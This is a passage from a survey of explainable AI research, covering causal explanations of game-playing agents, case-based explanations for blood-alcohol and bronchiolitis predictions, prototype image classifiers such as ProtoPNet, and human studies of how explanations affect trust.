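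In what psychologists call an opportunity chain, A enables B, and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which allows ice to form, and the ice causes an accident. In the game, the agent can't train marines until it has built barracks. The researchers call the later, enabled action the distal action. To find it, they trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of states and actions in order, to predict the next action in the chain. The program mentions the predicted action only if it belongs to the causal chain of the current one. A typical explanation is that the agent trained a marine because it had fewer than the optimal 18 units and because this would enable it to attack.

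The group tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Every participant saw one scenario with no explanation, one with the original causal explanations and one with the new ones. In a battle scenario, participants predicted the agent's next action correctly 60% of the time with the new explanations and 38% with none. In a rescue scenario, they were correct 80% of the time with the new explanations and 62% with none. Accuracy with the original causal explanations was in between, and the new ones were not significantly better in either scenario.

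The largest effect came from a scenario where participants had to help the agent build something. They chose the right action 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the original ones and 46% with none. This was also the only scenario where people rated the new explanations significantly higher on all four quality scales. But participants were asked what they should do next, so the result shows that the explanations helped them cooperate with the agent, which is not quite the same as predicting its actions. The original explanations did worse than in the first study. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the battle scenario, and in a second statistical test that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

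### Learning the graph from play

The group drew the graphs for all these scenarios by hand and acknowledged that this might be infeasible in larger domains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the hand-made causal model as the work's shortcoming.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) removed the need for experts to supply the arrows. Their program draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. It then simulates the next several steps of play and highlights the paths that lead from the current state to the rewards. They also used the learned model to train the agent, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. It does tie the explanations more closely to the agent's behavior, just as XPLAIN's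 medical model shaped both its advice and its explanations. But the agent still picks its actions with a policy, which is not guaranteed to follow the highlighted paths.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues added small random nudges to the actions of trained policies, including one for a table-tennis robot, and recorded how the total reward changed. From this they learned a causal model with one cause, which summarises the states and actions, and one effect, the reward. They prove that for a broad class of systems, if such a model fits exactly, it is the only one that does, apart from changes of scale and starting point. Without this uniqueness, several different explanations might fit the data equally well. The method shows which parts of a robot's behaviour make it succeed or fail, but not why the policy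 behaves that way.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) returned to strategy games with MicroRTS, a simplified game for research. Experts still chose the variables, such as the number of barracks on each side, but the program found the arrows between them. For each pair of variables, it estimated how much a rise in one would change the other, accounting for the remaining variables, and drew an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates had the same sign. Predictions from the graphs matched the agent's actions 86.0% of the time in a small version of the game, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The decision tree did better in a simpler pole-balancing task.

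Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. They ran a small study in which eight experienced strategy game players each predicted what would happen next, once with a causal graph and once with earlier game states and scores for each feature's importance. All eight were right with the graph, compared with four without it, a result Zhang and colleagues treat as exploratory. One player was confused by a pair of arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in what to produce, so people may need some training to read even a correct graph.

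### Making a model's own concepts drive its output

If the arrows in a causal graph are learned, people don't have to draw them, but the graph can still describe the wrong thing. Other work puts the causal variables inside the model that makes the decision. The model converts its input into concepts that people have named, such as "climb" or "dive", then computes its output from those concepts alone. An experimenter can change a concept's value inside the model and see whether the output changes.

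Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, show that naming the concepts correctly is not enough. One of their test cases is a simulated aircraft that follows another through its manoeuvres. It has four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive), two of which apply at any moment. The researchers compared pairs of situations that differed in one concept, such as lead versus lag pursuit, and swapped the concepts' internal values between them a step at a time. If neither aircraft was diving, swapping the values for "dive" should hardly have moved the controls.

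An earlier design identified the pursuit concepts correctly 91.2% of the time and the climb and dive concepts 98.2% of the time. Yet the concepts that applied carried only 50.0% of the effect on the controls, the share they would have if the effect were spread evenly over all four concepts. A pilot who read "lead pursuit, climb" on a display would have seen a correct description of the manoeuvre, but those two concepts would have accounted for only about half of the effect on the controls.

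Rountree and colleagues' own network, CCW-Net, raised the share to 94.5%. Most of the gain came from its architecture, which pushes the internal value of an absent concept towards zero so that it contributes little. This alone brought the share to 88.1%. The rest came from training, which penalised the network when absent concepts affected the output, when the present ones alone could not produce the right output, or when the separate effects didn't add up to the total. The result depended on good labels. In another experiment on the aircraft, mislabelling 10% of the training data cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but barely changed the accuracy of the concepts, so checking that accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

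These are causes in the model, which the StarCraft II chains did not establish. They apply to the network that Rountree and colleagues tested, which keeps most of an existing policy but replaces its final stage with one trained to imitate the expert's actions. If an operator kept flying the aircraft with the original policy and used the new network only to label the display, the explanation would again come from a surrogate.

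## Case-based systems for blood alcohol and bronchiolitis that show a past case

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and reusing or adapting its solution. A case-based program can show people the past case it used to reach its answer, whereas the StarCraft II agent's explanations came from a separate model of the game. Gates and Leake note that researchers have long regarded interpretability as one of the main advantages of case-based reasoning. Much of the evidence on whether people benefit comes from systems for drinkers' blood alcohol and for bronchiolitis, a viral infection that affects young children.

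### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

A case-based program works in a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve: the program compares the new problem with its stored cases and picks the most similar one, or several.
2. Reuse: it copies the past solution, or adapts it to fit the differences between the two problems.
3. Revise: a person or a test checks the solution, and the program corrects it if it was wrong.
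4. Retain: the program stores the solved problem as a new case.

A drink-driving program would find a similar past drinker, copy that person's result, compare it with a breathalyser reading and store the new drinker as a case. Gates and Leake point out that a full explanation of the retrieval might have to include earlier decisions about which cases to keep, since the program can only retrieve cases it has stored.

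To retrieve a case, the program needs a measure of similarity. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give a common one. The program scores how alike the two cases are on each feature, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average:

Sim(X, Q) = Σ wₐ × simₐ(X, Q) ÷ Σ wₐ

Here X is the stored case, Q is the new one, and wₐ is the weight of feature a. For a number, such as units of alcohol, the similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the difference to the largest possible difference. For a category, such as sex, it is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Meals have an order (nothing, snack, lunch, full meal), so the program can treat neighbouring meals as partly alike. A snack and a lunch are one step apart out of a possible three, so their similarity is 2/3.

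### The nearest of three drinkers

The slight woman from the earlier example had five measures in two hours after a snack. The table below compares her with three invented past drinkers. The numbers in brackets are the similarities on each feature, assuming that units can differ by at most 10 and drinking times by at most five hours.

| | New drinker | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
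| Sex | Woman | Woman (1) | Man (0) | Woman (1) |
| Frame | Slight | Slight (1) | Slight (1) | Heavy (0) |
| Units | 5 | 3 (0.8) | 5 (1) | 7 (0.8) |
| Meal | Snack | Full meal (0.33) | Snack (1) | Nothing (0.67) |
| Hours | 2 | 2 (1) | 3 (0.8) | 4 (0.6) |
| Result | Unknown | Under the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Similarity with equal weights | | **0.83** | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Similarity with units and meal counted double | | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.65 |

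With equal weights, Case A is the nearest neighbour and the program classifies the woman as under the limit. If the designers double the weights for units and meal, Case B becomes the nearest and the program classifies her as over. Only the weights differ between the two results, and the chosen case doesn't show them.

The user might still object to the first verdict. The woman in Case A drank less and ate more, so her being under the limit is poor evidence about someone who had five measures and a snack. Showing the case makes that objection possible, which is an advantage over a bare verdict, but the user must already know how drink and food affect blood alcohol.

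Many programs let several neighbours vote, each with a weight equal to its similarity. If all three cases vote, with equal feature weights, "over" wins by 0.76 + 0.61 = 1.37 to 0.83, even though the most similar drinker was under the limit. If the program then displayed Case B, it would show a case that counted towards the verdict but hide a closer one that counted against it. Cummins and Bridge discuss a vote of 0.80 to 0.75 and argue that concealing such a close result is at least misleading, and in some fields dangerous.

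### Why a case nearer the boundary can be more convincing

The similarity formula ignores whether a past case's value is higher or lower than the new one. It treats three units and seven units as equally similar to five, but they are very different as evidence. If someone was over the limit after seven units, that is only weak evidence that a person who had five was over it too.

Doyle (2005), in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed showing a case that lies between the new one and the decision boundary, the line between the two verdicts. This supports an *a fortiori* argument, in which a conclusion that held in a weaker case must hold in a stronger one. In a hypothetical example, the files also contain two other slight women who were over the limit after two hours. One had six units and a snack, and her similarity to the new drinker is 0.98 by the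 equal-weight formula. The other had four units and lunch, for a similarity of 0.91. The six-unit woman is more similar, but the four-unit woman's case gives the better argument because she drank less, ate more and was still over the limit.

To find such cases, Doyle and colleagues first classified the new case in the usual way, then searched separately for one to show. For each feature and verdict, an expert had to specify how useful a given difference would be. When the verdict was "over", a past drinker who had consumed slightly less than the new one scored highly, while one who had consumed more scored badly. In a test of nine cases, an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in all but one, where the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case.

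Cummins and Bridge wanted the same kind of explanation without asking experts for all those judgements. The simplest form of their method finds the nearest case on the other side of the boundary, then picks the case most similar to that opposing case from those that share the new case's verdict. They tested it on breathalyser records of 127 people from Dublin pubs, taken on one evening in February 2005, and asked 30 staff and students which of two past cases better convinced them of a prediction. Of the 30, 27 preferred the case chosen by the simplest form to the one chosen by Doyle's method. More than half had already heard of the idea of marginal cases, but 13 of the 14 who had not also preferred the simplest form's choice.

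These comparisons included only correct predictions, so they show which cases make people more confident when the system is right, but not how a marginal case affects their confidence when it is wrong. Cummins and Bridge warn that cases near the boundary are more likely to contain recording errors, such as a misreported meal. A case that records the wrong number of units drunk could be a very persuasive argument for a wrong prediction.

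Cummins and Bridge also acknowledge that the nearest neighbours determine the verdict and that the program then shows the case of a different drinker. They consider this only a small loss of faithfulness, but it means the explanation supports the verdict instead of showing how the program reached it. Someone checking the program for bad similarity weights would need to see the neighbours it used.

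### People found cases more convincing than rules

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) describes what Gates and Leake believe was the first study of past cases as explanations with human subjects. Cunningham's team built a case-based program to predict blood-alcohol levels and showed its predictions to 37 people in three forms: with a past case, with a rule, or with no explanation. The participants rated how convincing each one was. Cases scored significantly better than rules.

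Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, suggest that this is because a past case is usually a fact that nobody disputes, whereas users may not understand or accept a rule. That seems right, but a true case may not be relevant. Even if nobody disputes that the woman in Case A was under the limit, the user still needs to know whether she resembles the new drinker in the ways that matter.

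A rule is useful because people can apply it to other drinkers, and convincingness is the measure least likely to reflect that. The participants in 2003 rated predictions but did not have to make their own.

*The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a preliminary study with 12 people in which the program showed more than the past case. It also generated a text about how the past case differed from the current one and an estimate of its confidence. If that estimate was low, it added a case with the opposite outcome. The notes of caution seemed to damage users' confidence. Nugent and colleagues present this as a drawback because they aimed to instil confidence, but people ought to be less confident when the program is unsure. If the study had measured correct decisions, the same reaction might have counted as a success.

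### Doctors judged past cases of bronchiolitis

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle and Cunningham, 2006) applied the method in a clinical setting, whereas nobody in the blood-alcohol studies was responsible for a patient. The system advised whether to admit a child with bronchiolitis to hospital, and clinicians at the Kern Medical Center in California evaluated it. For each child, it displayed a recommendation, a past case, a short text comparing the two children, and a confidence level.

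One sample printout recommended admission. It cited an older child who had responded better to treatment but whom doctors had still admitted. This is an *a fortiori* argument, like the one about the woman who had four units and lunch. The text then listed points against the argument. The new patient had needed less effort to breathe before treatment, had more oxygen in the blood, and had a lower heart rate after treatment. But the table above the text gave both children a heart rate of 129. The program may have adjusted for age or rounded the figures, but a doctor could not tell from the printout.

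Doyle and Cunningham concluded that explanations of this kind make the system more useful to practitioners. According to Gates and Leake, 106 domain experts rated their confidence in the system and whether the past case was appropriate, and 14 experts compared the chosen case with the nearest neighbour. The 106 are probably evaluations rather than people. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008), a later paper on the same system, analysed 109 patients, with ratings from 12 clinicians who had treated them and two specialist reviewers. A hundred judgements from a dozen colleagues are weaker evidence than judgements from a hundred doctors, because one enthusiast can supply many of them.

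The advantage of marginal cases also depended on the task. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* (2023) that people in the 2006 study preferred them to nearest neighbours for bronchiolitis, but not for blood alcohol or for a third, online-clinic task. Doyle and his co-authors thought the many features of bronchiolitis made it harder for people to see for themselves which outcome each difference favoured. They also tried adding the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar past case with the opposite outcome. This made little difference overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

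Walsh and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could rely on one or two specialists to judge such a system. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The doctors broadly agreed on whether the recommendation was right, with kappa between 0.49 and 0.56. They agreed less on whether the past case was useful, with kappa at 0.36 between the treating clinicians and one specialist and about zero for the other two comparisons. The treating clinicians gave higher ratings than the specialists, so a past case may be more useful to people with less experience of the disease.

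The clinicians saw each printout only on their next shift, after they had decided what to do. Walsh and colleagues arranged this so that an experimental system could not influence anyone's treatment, but it also meant the study could not test whether the past case would have helped a doctor reject bad advice.

A past patient's record may also leave out why doctors admitted the child. Walsh and colleagues mention reasons such as the number of free beds, how far away the family lived and whether the parents seemed reliable. The system compared nine clinical features, none of which covered these factors. If doctors had once admitted a fairly healthy child because the parents lived two hours away, the system could present that case as medical support for admitting another child. A reader would then draw the wrong lesson from an accurate record.

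A rule also prevented the system from discharging babies younger than two months. It applied to nine of the 122 patients enrolled, whom Walsh and colleagues excluded from their analysis. For such a baby, a past case might have supported admission, but the rule would have been the reason for the recommendation.

### Four displays and a system that was often wrong

Gates and colleagues returned to blood alcohol for their own experiment, using 85 cases of people leaving a pub. They recruited 110 participants and analysed data from the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. In each trial, participants entered a drinker's details, and the program predicted whether that person was over the limit and showed one of four displays. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they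 expected to trust the system's future decisions.

One display showed only the most similar past drinker. Two others added a summary of similarities and differences, as a table or as text. The fourth, the counterexample display, showed the nearest drinker over the limit beside the nearest one under it. The counterexample display scored lower than all the others, although Gates and colleagues had expected the extra information to help. The table below gives the gap in points, adjusted for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were. Each figure is the midpoint of a 95% confidence interval from the paper.

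| Points above the counterexample display | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Nearest case with a table of similarities | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Nearest case with a text about similarities | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

All nine gaps are statistically significant, but each is less than half a point. The table and the text did not do significantly better than the nearest case on its own.

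Gates and colleagues chose the 12 drinkers so that the program would be wrong about half of them, and they did not tell participants which. The program was therefore about as accurate as guessing on these trials, and anyone who fully understood this should have said that they would not trust its future decisions. Yet average trust ratings for every display were above the middle of the scale, at roughly 3.4 to 4.2, and they did not change significantly as people saw more examples.

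People may have noticed some of the errors. Whether a prediction was wrong significantly affected all three ratings, and the similarity of the past case affected convincingness and trust. Wrong predictions and poor matches appeared to lower the ratings, but Gates and colleagues said they could not state this definitively. Even if they did, giving a wrong prediction a slightly lower score falls far short of rejecting it.

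The errors also make the low ratings for counterexamples harder to interpret. There are only two possible verdicts, so whenever the program was wrong, the nearest unlike neighbour had the correct one. The counterexample display therefore showed a case with the correct verdict for about half the drinkers. A lower rating for convincingness was the proper response if that case made people doubt a wrong prediction. But if the display lowered ratings for correct predictions just as much, it merely confused people. Gates and colleagues reported the gaps across all trials together, so their results don't separate these two possibilities.

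They also tested whether people would prefer a system that made its search for a case more visible. The program took all the details at once from 26 participants and asked the other 63 one question at a time, either in an order designed to narrow down the cases quickly or starting with drinks and food. Neither the format nor the order of the questions made a significant difference to the ratings. But a sequence of questions shows only part of how the program retrieves a case, because it doesn't show how much each answer counts, though in this experiment every feature had the same weight.

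Gates and colleagues find the result encouraging for systems that combine past cases with a neural network's similarity measure, because an opaque measure may not make the decision seem less well explained. But if people are equally satisfied whether or not they can see how the program selected a case, anyone inspecting the system can't use their satisfaction to detect a bad selection.

### Trust, prediction and errors in newer studies

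Research on other kinds of explanation also suggests that trust can rise without understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Explanations given as pictures, rules or ordinary language all increased participants' overall trust scores, with no significant difference between formats. Participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not show the same improvement.

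People may act on that trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a study in which both examples and rules led users to rely more on an AI's predictions, often including incorrect ones, without making their final decisions more accurate. The pub drinkers' cases carry the same risk, because a real person's breathalyser reading can make a bad comparison look like evidence.

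Researchers can measure such errors directly. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), participants saw three similar examples and then judged whether a program had correctly classified a handwritten digit. They did this for 36 digits, half of which the program had got wrong. That study used examples to explain a neural network, but the same test would work for predictions about drinkers. Gates and colleagues already had the wrong predictions and needed only to ask people which ones they would overrule.

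*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports another behavioural measure, in which participants estimated what the AI would predict for a new example. Some had learned from counterfactual explanations, which state a changed input that would have led to a different output. Only counterfactual explanations that gave an interval of values, rather than a single point, significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. A nearest unlike neighbour is also a single point on the other side of the decision boundary, so it may tell people too little about where the boundary runs, though the experiment did not show anyone stored cases. Warren and colleagues had earlier tested people's predictions in a blood-alcohol task, but with counterfactual and causal explanations.

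How well people know the subject also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who already knew the answer to a problem judged a language model's answer most accurately when they saw no explanation. Some participants in the blood-alcohol studies may likewise have relied on what they knew about drinking and barely used the cases.

### What a visible case leaves out

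The claim that case-based systems are intrinsically interpretable is strongest for a program that copies its answer from the most similar past case and shows that case to the user. The user can then check the case for mistakes. If they find that the breathalyser was faulty when the past case was recorded, they know that the new verdict is unreliable. None of the explanations of the StarCraft II agent allowed such a direct check.

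But Nugent and Cunningham write that case-based systems are "not wholly transparent", because the similarity measure can contain much of the system's knowledge about the subject. Experts may share that knowledge and see why a case is relevant, while novices may not. Nugent and Cunningham proposed ranking the features by their effect on each individual prediction, since a feature that matters for one person may hardly matter for another. Such a ranking could have shown the user that the verdict for the slight woman depended on how heavily the system weighted units and meals.

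Even a list of similarities can mislead. If the new drinker and a past one both had a full meal, they are more similar, but the meal is no reason to think the new drinker is over the limit. David McSherry addressed this by designing a system that separates the features supporting a verdict from those opposing it. However, its labels came from a statistical model of the whole data set, and Nugent and Cunningham point out that such a model may not describe what the case-based program does.

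Adaptation can hide more than the weights do, though none of the studies above involved it. Suppose a program predicts breathalyser readings, with a limit of 36. The new drinker had five units, and the program retrieves a man who had four and a reading of 32. An adaptation rule adds 7 for each extra unit, so the program predicts 39 and a verdict of "over". If the screen shows only the man and his result, it explains that verdict with a drinker who was *under* the limit. It leaves out the rule that added 7, and a mistake in that rule would affect every drinker whose case the program adapted.

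Some case-based systems, including one for breast cancer treatment, print each step of an adaptation. In 2021, Gates and Leake surveyed sixteen projects on explaining case-based systems. Five included studies with human subjects, but none of those studies used data involving adaptation. They knew of only one test of similarity explanations with people, in which two experts looked at a visual comparison of drug-tablet formulas.

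## Image classifiers that explain a decision by similar examples

The programs for drinkers and for children with bronchiolitis compared named features, such as units of alcohol or heart rate. A photograph has only coloured pixels, and two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. An image classifier therefore uses a neural network to turn each picture into a new set of numbers, then compares those. People can't make sense of the numbers, so the designers show them pictures that the program treats as similar.

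There are two main ways to build such a classifier. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with pieces of past images. In a twin system, a neural network classifies the image without this comparison, and a separate case-based program then looks for similar images to show as an explanation.

### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and trained it on photographs of 200 species of bird. It learns ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is meant to represent a typical part, such as a head or a wing. ProtoPNet classifies a new photograph in five steps:

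1. A convolutional network, a standard type of network for images, reduces the photograph to a 7 × 7 grid of patches. It describes each patch with a list of numbers, 128 of them in the smallest version.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance between every prototype and every patch by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
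3. It converts each squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

Suppose the lists had only three numbers and ε were 0.0001. A prototype head is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and one patch of the new photograph is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). The differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so d² is 0.02 and the score is log(1.02 ÷ 0.0201), or about 3.9. Another patch, (0.3, 0.7, 0.5), has a squared distance of 0.5 and scores 1.1, so ProtoPNet keeps the higher score, 3.9. A patch identical to the prototype would score 9.2.

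The table below completes the example with two invented species that have two prototypes each.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Species A, wing | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Species B, head | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Species B, wing | 0.08 | 2.6 |

If only a species' own prototypes count toward its total, each with a weight of 1, A gets 6.3 and B gets 4.1. A final function turns these totals into probabilities, giving A about 90%. The breakdown shows that the wing looked slightly more like B's and that A scored higher because of the head. Someone who noticed a twig across the bird's head would have good reason to doubt the answer.

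The real weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. The last stage of training then pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on identifying a bird by which species it doesn't look like. In one example, ProtoPNet correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker, with a score of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing.

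### Giving each prototype a picture

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that the program keeps adjusting, and it need not match any real image. Two penalties guide the adjustments. One applies when a photograph has no patch close to any of its own species' prototypes, and the other applies when its patches come too close to the prototypes of other species.

The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch list from the training photographs of the same species, a step Chen and colleagues call projection. Each prototype is now the exact description of one patch in one photograph, so ProtoPNet can show the patch itself. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct prediction if it moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct species already had a large enough lead.

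Using prototypes did not lower ProtoPNet's accuracy much. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same convolutional network without prototypes, depending on the network used.

Chen and colleagues stress that the explanation is not post-hoc, because the network uses the comparisons when it classifies. This is true of the scores, since without the prototype head of species A, its 3.9 points would disappear from the total and B would win. The pictures are less exact. To show a prototype, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of values. But a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image, so the numbers for a patch can also reflect things outside the rectangle.

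### A twin looks for examples after the decision

Keane and Kenny add two conditions to this description of a twin system. The network and the case-based program must work on the same data, and the case-based program must take its feature weights from the network, which makes the examples relevant.

Their simplest example is a network that predicts house prices. If the case-based program used its own weights, it might show houses on the same street when the network had relied mostly on size. An early method got the weights from the network by setting one feature to zero, measuring how much the predicted price changed, and averaging the change over all the training houses. If the average change was 90,000 for size and 10,000 for the number of rooms, size would count nine times as much as the number of rooms in the search for similar houses. Later methods, such as the one Nugent and Cunningham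 used for drinkers, calculate new weights for each case.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, did the same for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. They extracted weights from the network and used them to find the training images nearest to the new one. In an example from Keane and Kenny, the network classifies a 6 as a 0, and the twin displays training images that look like 6s but are labeled 0. A developer who saw this would know to check the labels.

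Removing one of these images from the case-based program would change the examples shown but not the network's answer, so the twin's faithfulness depends on how well the extracted weights capture what the network does. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022) claims that twin systems are more faithful to the network than the alternatives it compared. But two systems can reach the same answers through different reasoning, as with the short decision trees that imitate a larger model.

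Keane and Kenny don't count ProtoPNet as a twin system, because its case-based reasoning is part of the network itself. Their 2019 survey found 21 twin systems, but fewer than five papers with an adequate test of whether the cases helped people.

### A head that matches a belly

People who look at a ProtoPNet explanation see two pictures, not the two lists of 128 numbers that the network compares. They will probably assume that the network rated the pictures as similar for the same reasons they would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanation works only if patches that ProtoPNet rates as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested each direction with the same set of bird photographs.

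For the first test, they changed the colour values in parts of a photograph to move a match from one place to another. The changes were at most 8 on a scale of 255, too small for people to see. In one example, ProtoPNet had matched a prototype head to the bird's head. After the changes, it matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's belly, but still named the right species.

They then tried this on 200 photographs that the network had classified correctly, using the five strongest prototypes for each. They counted an attempt as successful if, for at least one of the five prototypes, another part of the picture now scored higher than the original part. They also tried a defence called adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with this kind of noise added.

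| Convolutional network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs where the match moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence helped, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. However, moving one match out of five is a fairly easy target, and noise like this doesn't occur by accident. The result matters most where somebody has a motive to misrepresent a system's reasons.

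In the second test, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, as JPEG files. Compression leaves faint marks that people barely notice. A ProtoPNet trained on this mixture classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when they had been compressed in the same way, but only 44.8% of the originals. The scores of the strongest prototypes also fell sharply on the originals, although the birds looked the same. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but its explanations still consisted of pictures of bird parts.

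These explanations correctly show that the patch matched the prototype and that the match counted towards the answer, but they don't show why the two matched. If the prototype is a picture of a head, the match could be based on the head's shape, its colour or the compression marks in the image. MYCIN's English templates, by contrast, had fixed meanings, so a doctor who read that an organism was rod-shaped knew which condition the program had checked.

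Hoffmann and colleagues mostly fixed the compression problem by compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species. The network then correctly classified 76.3% of the original photographs, about the same as a ProtoPNet trained without compression. But a developer would have to suspect compression before trying this, and the explanations wouldn't have given them a reason to. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people are worse at noticing an odd match than with birds.

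### Replies in later prototype networks

Several early successors to ProtoPNet changed the prototypes without addressing this objection. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes three of them. NP-ProtoPNet made more use of evidence against a species, Gen-ProtoPNet allowed prototypes to cover larger patches, and XProtoNet allowed them to vary in position and size.

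*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which predates Hoffmann's paper, adds a second explanation to the prototypes ProtoPNet has already learned. It is meant to show what makes an image match a prototype. This could help a reader who sees a picture of a head and wonders what about it matters. But a separate method produces the second explanation, so someone has to check its faithfulness too.

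*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reviews more recent replies. Huang and colleagues proposed a consistency score, which roughly measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same body part in different photographs, and a stability score, which roughly measures whether it still does after someone adds noise. They also designed a network to do better on both. Ma and colleagues show several training images for each prototype instead of one. A single picture of a red head could represent either redness or heads, but if the other pictures include red wings and red tails, the reader can guess that the prototype represents colour.

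Users can also help repair the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents YoursProtoP, a system that shows people the patches that match a prototype and asks whether they belong together. If a user thinks the prototype mixes two different things, they pick out the concepts and the system splits it. In the study, 54 participants (18 each for birds, cars and pets) then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent.

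Consistency makes a prototype easier to understand, but it doesn't fully answer Hoffmann's objection. In the compression experiment, a prototype could have matched the head of every bird of a species even if much of its score came from compression marks on the photographs. Users would have seen only heads and had no reason to split the prototype.

### People believed more than half of the wrong predictions

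In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet, as part of a larger comparison of ways to explain image classifiers. They also tested ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype at each branch of a decision tree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for 19 studies of 50 each. Most participants would not have known the bird species, but Kim and colleagues also hid the names so that nobody could answer from knowledge alone.

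In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions, but they believed more of the correct ones (73.2%), so the explanations must have given them some information. With ProtoTree, they believed 62.8% of the wrong predictions and 66.0% of the correct ones.

In the other task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. However, for these two models Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so the ProtoPNet result doesn't show how often people would have rejected a bad set of matches. When Kim and colleagues gave the same task to people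 who saw heat maps, which colour the important regions of a photograph, accuracy fell from 71.2% on correctly classified birds to 26.4% on misclassified ones. Accuracy with ProtoPNet could also have been lower on misclassified birds.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the two image regions in each match looked, which tests Hoffmann's objection on ordinary photographs. People's ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). They had no statistically significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores in either task, but the published coefficients and p-values are consistent with a calculation on only about ten data points. That calculation could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so the ProtoTree result is clearer.

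The participants' opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their results. Across the studies, they rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they learned how they had done. They also said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

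*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's ratings are unreliable because people had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that participants did not follow the network's own process, because HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species. The first criticism applies to the similarity ratings, but less to the choice between four predictions, which had a right answer.

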